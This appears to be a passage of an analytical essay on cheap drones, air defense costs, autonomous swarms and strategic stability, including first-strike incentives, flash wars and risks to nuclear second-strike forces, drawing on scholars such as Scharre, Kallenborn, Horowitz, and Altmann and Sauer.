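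The reply works for a single shot, but over a long war, budgets and stocks matter as well. An attacker can buy 1,000 drones for $30 million, and stopping each with a $1 million missile would cost $1 billion. A rich country can afford that for a while, but it may not be able to buy that many missiles at any price. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025 for all customers. Russia fired an average of 75 ballistic missiles a month at Ukraine in early 2026. At that rate, firing two interceptors at each missile would take 1,800 a year.

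The Iran war used up much of the world's supply of interceptors. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles averaged 37 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and fell to 17 percent in April. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) lists American use of interceptors in the Iran war as a possible cause. An interceptor fired at a cheap drone in the Gulf may therefore be unavailable to stop a ballistic missile aimed at Kyiv.

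### The engineering case for the defender

In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that "the bomber will always get through". Radar helped prove him wrong in 1940. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) ask whether people are now making the same mistake about drones, and base their answer mainly on radar engineering.

They examine three features that supposedly help drones slip past air defenses.

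- **Small size** helps less than it seems. The distance at which a radar detects an object varies with the fourth root of how strongly the object reflects, so a drone that reflects one-sixteenth as much is still visible at half the distance.
- **Low speed** helps because radars usually filter out slow objects as harmless. Operators can change the filters.
- **Low altitude** hides a drone behind the horizon, but a radar on a mast, a mountain or an aircraft sees farther.

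Calcara and colleagues conclude that current drones will not consistently beat a country with modern, connected air defenses. They are more cautious about the future, but object that forecasters often assume drones will improve while radars stay the same.

Their study covers only drones above 600 kilograms. They left out mini- and microdrones because they thought short range and small payloads limited those drones to the battlefield. A Shahed weighs around 200 kilograms, which is below their threshold, but it can fly more than 1,000 kilometers and reach cities. Their reasoning about detection applies to it fairly well, and Ukraine finds and shoots down most Shaheds. But that reasoning doesn't establish whether a defender can afford to keep shooting them down when thousands come each month.

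### What works against drones in 2026

Interceptor drones, which are small, fast drones that ram an attacking drone or explode beside it, have done the most to lower the cost of defense. They destroyed about 30 percent of the drones Ukraine shot down in the May 13–14 attack, according to an adviser to its defense minister. One model, the Sting, costs about $2,300, while a Shahed costs at least $35,000. Even if Ukraine used five Stings for each Shahed, it would spend about a third of what Russia did.

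Ukraine's defense minister reported that interceptor systems shot down more than 33,000 Russian drones of all types in March 2026, including small drones near the front (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Gulf states are now seeking the technology, and Ukraine had sent them more than 200 drone pilots by March.

The need for human pilots also limits interceptor drones. Pilots struggle in fog and over open water, where they have few landmarks, and up to 50 attacking drones can arrive within 30 seconds. Autonomy would help the defender here, because interceptors that could find and chase targets by themselves would ease both problems.

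Guns are cheap to fire and have a good combat record in Ukraine, but they reach only a few kilometers, so they can protect a power station but not a region. Jamming uses no ammunition, and many of the drones Ukraine counts as stopped had lost their way. However, Russia fits its long-range drones with antennas that resist jamming. Autonomy also helps the attacker here, because a drone that navigates by its own cameras needs no signal that defenders could jam.

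Lasers and microwave weapons could cost very little per shot, but they have been used much less in combat. Israel disclosed in 2025 that lasers had shot down dozens of Hezbollah drones in 2024, and its forces received the first full-power Iron Beam laser in December 2025. A laser can engage only one target at a time, and clouds and dust weaken its beam.

A microwave weapon can disable many drones at once, so it could directly counter attacks that overwhelm defenses with numbers. In an August 2025 demonstration, the American company Epirus used one to bring down 49 drones at once. The result is promising, but the test was at short range against drones the company knew were coming, so it doesn't show that such weapons could protect a whole country's refineries.

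### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Some researchers worry more about drones built to kill very large numbers of people than about drones sent to destroy things. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones find their victims by facial recognition and kill them with small explosive charges. The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018.

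Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind the film, argues that if each weapon finds its own victim, a few people could launch a million of them. A massacre with rifles needs many people willing to shoot, and some may refuse. He says autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, reaches a similar conclusion about fully autonomous armed swarms. His reasons are that they could cause mass casualties and can't distinguish civilians from soldiers well enough. He thinks a massive swarm would have to be autonomous because no human team could direct it.

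The classification has legal consequences. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit but doesn't define them. Kallenborn cites a study that found 20 definitions of the term within the US government alone. His second reason might also weaken as recognition software improves. Russell's argument would not, since the weapons in the film are frightening partly because they choose targets so precisely.

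Kallenborn doubts that swarms would make good strategic deterrents. A threat deters best when the enemy is sure it will work, but a swarm faces many possible defenses, so he expects nuclear weapons to remain more reliable. He also expects costs to rise as swarms become more sophisticated.

In 2017, Paul Scharre also objected to the film, doubting that governments would mass-produce such weapons to kill civilians, that defenses would be as ineffective as the film suggests, or that terrorists could obtain and launch the weapons on that scale. Terrorists also have simpler ways to kill, and a group that wants political concessions may hurt its cause by killing at random.

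Ukraine's interception rates only partly support Scharre, because they are for fairly large drones that fly for hours toward an alerted country. Spiderweb's drones started close to their targets and met little resistance. Neither case involved an autonomous swarm hunting people, and we have no combat data to estimate how well a city would cope with one.

### Who gains from low prices?

Cheap drones let weaker forces attack targets farther away. In Sudan's civil war, the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, have struck Port Sudan, more than 1,000 kilometers from any territory they hold. The Houthis disrupted a major trade route without a real navy.

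The Houthis, though, received weapons and parts from Iran, and Feldstein says the United Arab Emirates supplied the Rapid Support Forces with Chinese Wing Loong II drones. These are large, expensive aircraft of the kind Calcara and colleagues studied. Weak air defenses and a rich sponsor explain their success in Sudan better than low prices do.

Strong states can use the same weapons against opponents who cannot defend against them. Feldstein cites Gaza, where he says AI systems helped Israel generate targets at ten times the earlier rate and drones then helped it strike them. He expects most wars to be similarly lopsided, rather than defensive stalemates between equals.

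Sustained attacks also favor the side that can produce the most drones. If 38 percent of the drones Russia launched in May 2026 were decoys, as in December, and the rest cost $35,000 each, Russia spent more than $160 million that month, not counting the decoys. No armed group could keep that up without a state's support. But an armed group can still do serious damage when a few hits are enough, as the Houthis did to merchant shipping.

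Ukraine is the best example of a weaker state succeeding in a drone war, since it has stopped most of Russia's drones and hit most of Russia's major refineries. But Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. It also had an established arms industry before the war and has received foreign money since. The low price of each drone would not be enough for most weak states to do the same.

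## Does autonomy make a first strike or unintended escalation more likely?

An army can buy more cheap drones than it has people to fly them. If every drone needs a pilot, flying 10,000 at once takes 10,000 pilots, each of whom takes time to train. Scharre told 80,000 Hours in late 2025 that autonomy would end this one-to-one ratio, since one person could send out 100 drones with a single instruction. Once an army has a good piloting program, it can copy it onto every drone it owns at almost no cost. Factories, transport and maintenance would still limit the size of the force.

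Autonomy could also change how forces coordinate. Armies organize soldiers into squads, platoons and companies largely because no commander can give orders directly to 10,000 people. Scharre compares the problem to a soccer match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls. People would have to organize themselves very differently to play it, but software could track every ball and send players to each one.

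### How much autonomy do Russia and Ukraine use?

Russia and Ukraine both now fly drones that use artificial intelligence, according to Kakissis (2026), *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. Often the software only helps the pilot. Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* describes a program that can spot a target from a kilometer away, before the pilot has seen it, and draw a box around it. The title means "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator", which suggests that some drones can already do more. But 24 Канал's *Автономність без контролю* reported in September 2026 that people still had the decisive role and that the move to full autonomy was gradual. President Zelenskyy has warned that artificial intelligence could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

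Swarms are rarer. The Cipher Brief cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Ukrainian units had used swarm software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones each time. A hundred missions with eight drones each would use 800 drones, while Ukraine was using more than 200,000 a month. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, told The Cipher Brief that the components of a true swarm existed but nobody had fully combined them. The hard part is adapting when the target moves or the enemy interferes. In a 2022 Chinese test, dozens of drones found their way through a bamboo forest with nobody jamming or shooting at them.

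Scharre's forecast already looks too slow. He said in an interview that militaries might begin to use small swarms in 15 to 20 years, for scouting or for striking targets that people had approved. Ukraine was already using small groups of coordinating drones in combat at the time. He meant swarms becoming a regular part of military operations, and Ukraine's hundred missions don't amount to that, but the first step came much sooner than his timetable implies. He also admitted in the interview that progress in artificial intelligence keeps surprising him. Even so, in his *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026), he expects the wider change in warfare to take decades.

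### Does autonomy help the attacker?

In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn describes uses of autonomy that would help attackers and defenders. Swarms could destroy air defenses so that crewed aircraft can follow safely, but autonomy can also improve those defenses. Self-driving trucks could supply an advance, though they might become a burden if the convoy ran into an ambush that its software couldn't handle.

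Problems with reliability may favor the defender. Recognition software learns from examples, so it may recognize a tank on a sunny day but miss one in fog or behind a building. A defender can more easily arrange the surroundings to cause errors in an attacker's machines. Kallenborn cites the Uran-9, an unreliable robotic combat vehicle that Russia sent to Syria. It had trouble detecting enemies more than 1.25 miles away, and its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving. However, soldiers steered it by remote control, so it is only indirect evidence about autonomy.

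He thinks prices may also favor the defender. A defensive weapon should be cheaper because it may not need to move and its designers know roughly where it will fight. This argument is more convincing for mines and fixed guns than for interceptor drones, which have to chase their targets.

Kallenborn also raises the possibility that a government would be more willing to attack if it could do so without risking many of its own soldiers. That could make war more likely, even though it would not make the attack more likely to succeed.

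Anthony King, a British sociologist who studies war, argues in *Robot Wars* (2024) that scholars overestimate what autonomous swarms can do, underestimate how much they depend on other weapons, and wrongly presume that they will favor offense. In *AI, Automation, and War*, he also contends that armies will use artificial intelligence mainly to process data, and that it will not replace commanders and soldiers. The small number of swarm missions in Ukraine is consistent with his view of what swarms can do now, but it can't show what larger swarms would do.

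Others expect large swarms to help attackers. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS described to The Cipher Brief how a swarm might find air defenses on its route, send some drones ahead to draw their fire, and get the rest through the gap. Joey Gagnard, a former US Army warrant officer, said an attacker using swarms at large scale would currently have a decisive advantage. Neither claim has been tested in combat.

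Scharre also mentions an argument by Kenneth Payne, a scholar of war and artificial intelligence, that replacing soldiers with machines on both sides might remove one of the defender's advantages. People defending their homes have often fought harder than invaders, and machines have no such motive. Scharre doesn't know whether the argument is right, and he doubts that machines will replace soldiers completely.

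### Why a crisis could become more dangerous

Even if autonomy gave neither side an advantage in a long war, it could still make striking first more tempting. Suppose a government expects to lose F if it starts the war, S if the enemy strikes first, and nothing if peace holds. If it waits, its expected loss is p × S, where p is the probability that the enemy will attack. On this narrow calculation, it should strike first when

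p > F / S.

Suppose the government would lose F = 40 if it struck first and S = 50 if the enemy did. It should then wait unless it thinks an enemy attack is more than 80 percent likely. If new weapons make the opening blow more powerful, F might fall to 20 and S might rise to 80, which would lower the threshold to 25 percent. The enemy can make the same calculation, so p, the probability that it attacks, rises too.

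Larger opening salvos could change F and S in this way. Attackers already have reason to hit as many targets as possible at once. American planners expect that China would begin a war over Taiwan by firing missiles at US air bases, to crater the runways and hit aircraft and fuel depots. If the number of pilots no longer limited the number of drones, China could add thousands of cooperating drones to that attack.

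In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous swarms would give both sides a strong incentive to strike first. The attacker would risk few soldiers and little money, and the defender would struggle to stop drones arriving from many directions. They concede that each of these points would matter less alone. Their argument depends heavily on swarms being hard to stop, but so far Ukraine has stopped most of the simpler drones that Russia has sent in large numbers.

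Autonomy also makes military strength harder to judge. A government can count a rival's ships and aircraft, but Scharre points out that it can't easily tell whose swarm software is better without fighting. Both governments might therefore expect to win, which would make a peaceful settlement harder. People also tend to trust machines too much, and Scharre cites fatal crashes in which Tesla drivers relied on Autopilot in situations it couldn't handle.

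Horowitz argued in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills" that faster weapons could reward a first strike. But he added that leaders might hold back if they doubted their own weapons or didn't know how the enemy's were programmed to respond (Grauer 2020, *Article Review 137*). In the formula, such doubts raise F.

Uncertainty can therefore encourage or discourage an attack, depending on how confident leaders are. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects the danger to be greatest early in a technology's life, when people often overestimate how well it works. After some failures they may trust it too little, but their beliefs should become more accurate with more experience.

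Accidents are another risk, because a rival may mistake them for deliberate attacks. When Russian drones entered NATO airspace in 2025, Scharre thought Putin had intended it. If an autonomous drone crossed a border and hit something, the government on the other side might not know whether anyone had ordered the attack. It might also face public pressure to retaliate before it could find out.

Keeping a person involved doesn't always prevent such accidents. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. Operators were involved both times, but CNAS says the automation contributed to their failure to understand what the system was doing. The aircraft belonged to Britain and the United States, so neither government mistook the incident for an enemy attack. If a battery had shot down a rival's plane during a crisis, the rival might have taken it for a deliberate attack.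 Still, Scharre says there is no real historical example of an accidental war, though leaders have often miscalculated.

### Could machines start a flash war?

A flash war is fighting that escalates through machine interactions faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices suddenly collapsed. High-speed trading programs, which act far faster than people, played an essential part.

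Altmann and Sauer give a simpler example from 2011, when two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. This can happen if one program always charges slightly less than its competitor and the other always charges 27 percent more. Each rule might make sense alone, but together they raise the price by about a quarter each round, or roughly tenfold in ten rounds. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

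In the military version, two rival countries place autonomous swarms near each other during a crisis. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, because a swarm that waits may lose its chance to fight. One side's software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fire, and the other side's software would fire back. Neither country could test this interaction beforehand, since neither would have the other's software.

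Stock exchanges now use "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices move too sharply. An exchange can impose them on every trader, but no authority can impose a similar halt on two countries at war. Altmann and Sauer add that this danger of machine-to-machine escalation applies mainly when both sides have swarms.

Governments might accept the risk because they fear being slower than their rivals. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, asked what the United States should do if competitors "go to Terminators" that made bad decisions faster. CNAS describes a similar pressure on defenders, who may need more autonomy to respond to a swarm that keeps changing its attack. Each government could be making a reasonable choice, but the result could be that both sides have less time to correct a mistake.

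Scharre takes this danger seriously, but he says that software can't remove the time it takes to move things. Missiles might need 20 minutes to reach their targets, and an exchange of salvos could last several hours. Even a very fast ground invasion would take days. Cyberattacks are an exception, since they can disable computer systems within seconds. Travel times are a good reply to the idea that an entire war could be over before anyone noticed, but a weaker one to Altmann and Sauer, who describe swarms that are already close together when the shooting starts.

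Governments can also leave decisions about escalation to people. Scharre notes that a commander can tell people to defend themselves but not start a war, and they will try to apply that vague order to the situation. He is less sure that software would understand the consequences. Horowitz argues that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation and that militaries want weapons that work. Those are strong reasons for caution in peacetime, but a government might give up that control if it expected to lose because people were too slow.

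Better surveillance could make a surprise attack harder. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States saw the preparations and shared its intelligence with European allies. At the front, drones make it difficult to gather troops unseen. A government that can see its rival isn't preparing to attack has reason to lower p in the formula. But small drones hidden in trucks, which Ukraine used to surprise Russia in Operation Spiderweb, are harder to see than troops and tanks.

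Scharre thinks autonomy might make war more likely by creating uncertainty and overconfidence, or less likely by making surprise harder. He thinks much depends on how countries use the technology.

### Are nuclear forces becoming vulnerable?

Second-strike capability means having nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. It keeps a crisis stable because the attacker would suffer terribly too. If a country would suffer 95 units of harm by striking first and 100 by being struck first, striking first makes sense only when an enemy attack is more than 95 percent likely. If the country could destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons, it would suffer far less harm by striking first, so doing so would make sense even when an enemy attack was much less likely.

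Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive mainly because they are hard to find. Underwater sensors at narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could help an enemy detect submarines. Drones could follow missile trucks, and software could combine the drones' images with other intelligence. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that such tracking, together with precise conventional weapons, could endanger mobile nuclear forces. An attacker might then damage a rival's nuclear arsenal without using nuclear weapons.

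Horowitz explains why finding and destroying submarines and truck-mounted missiles in a first strike would be difficult. Small underwater drones have little power and struggle to communicate through water, and watching even the known passages submarines use would take a very large number of sensors. On land, an attacker must hit the trucks before they move, or keep tracking them and redirect the weapon in flight. A truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour would travel about 13 kilometers during a missile's 20-minute flight.

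A disarming strike would also have to succeed almost everywhere at once. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of a country's 100 mobile launchers, five would survive on average. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance against each one, assuming the outcomes were independent. Scharre calls a disarming strike "super unlikely" because the attacker would have to destroy nearly every weapon and also have missile defenses able to stop the one or two that survived.

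Bombers are easier targets because they spend much of their time on known airfields. The cheap, mostly human-guided drones in Ukraine's Spiderweb raid damaged some of Russia's bombers, but Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so the raid was far from a disarming strike.

A government may feel vulnerable to a disarming strike even when one is unrealistic. Scharre worries that such a government will build more weapons, or launch early in a crisis for fear of losing them. He thinks China's nuclear buildup is probably in part a response to American drones, satellites and other technology. If the United States then expands its arsenal to match both China and Russia, they may expand theirs again. Altmann and Sauer similarly expect the possibility of swarm attacks on nuclear forces to increase distrust, even if the attacker doubts they would work.

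Fear of losing quickly could have a similar effect. Horowitz warns that faster conventional war might push governments to adopt launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land, or to let lower-level commanders decide when to fire. He expects countries that doubt their second-strike forces to take more risks with automation, and suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States. He also links insecurity to automation in NTI's *Risky Business*.

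Automation in early-warning systems also carries risk. In 1983 a Soviet system mistook sunlight on clouds for five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. An automated system might have treated the warning as real, and developers have no data from real nuclear attacks to train a better system. Horowitz notes that good software could also help by detecting launches sooner and giving leaders more time to check.

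In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and Britain and France have made similar commitments. Scharre would like Russia to join them. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they would struggle to check how a country's launch software works. Scharre argues that the promise is worth making anyway, because a government that considers automated launch unwise has reason to avoid it whatever its rivals do.
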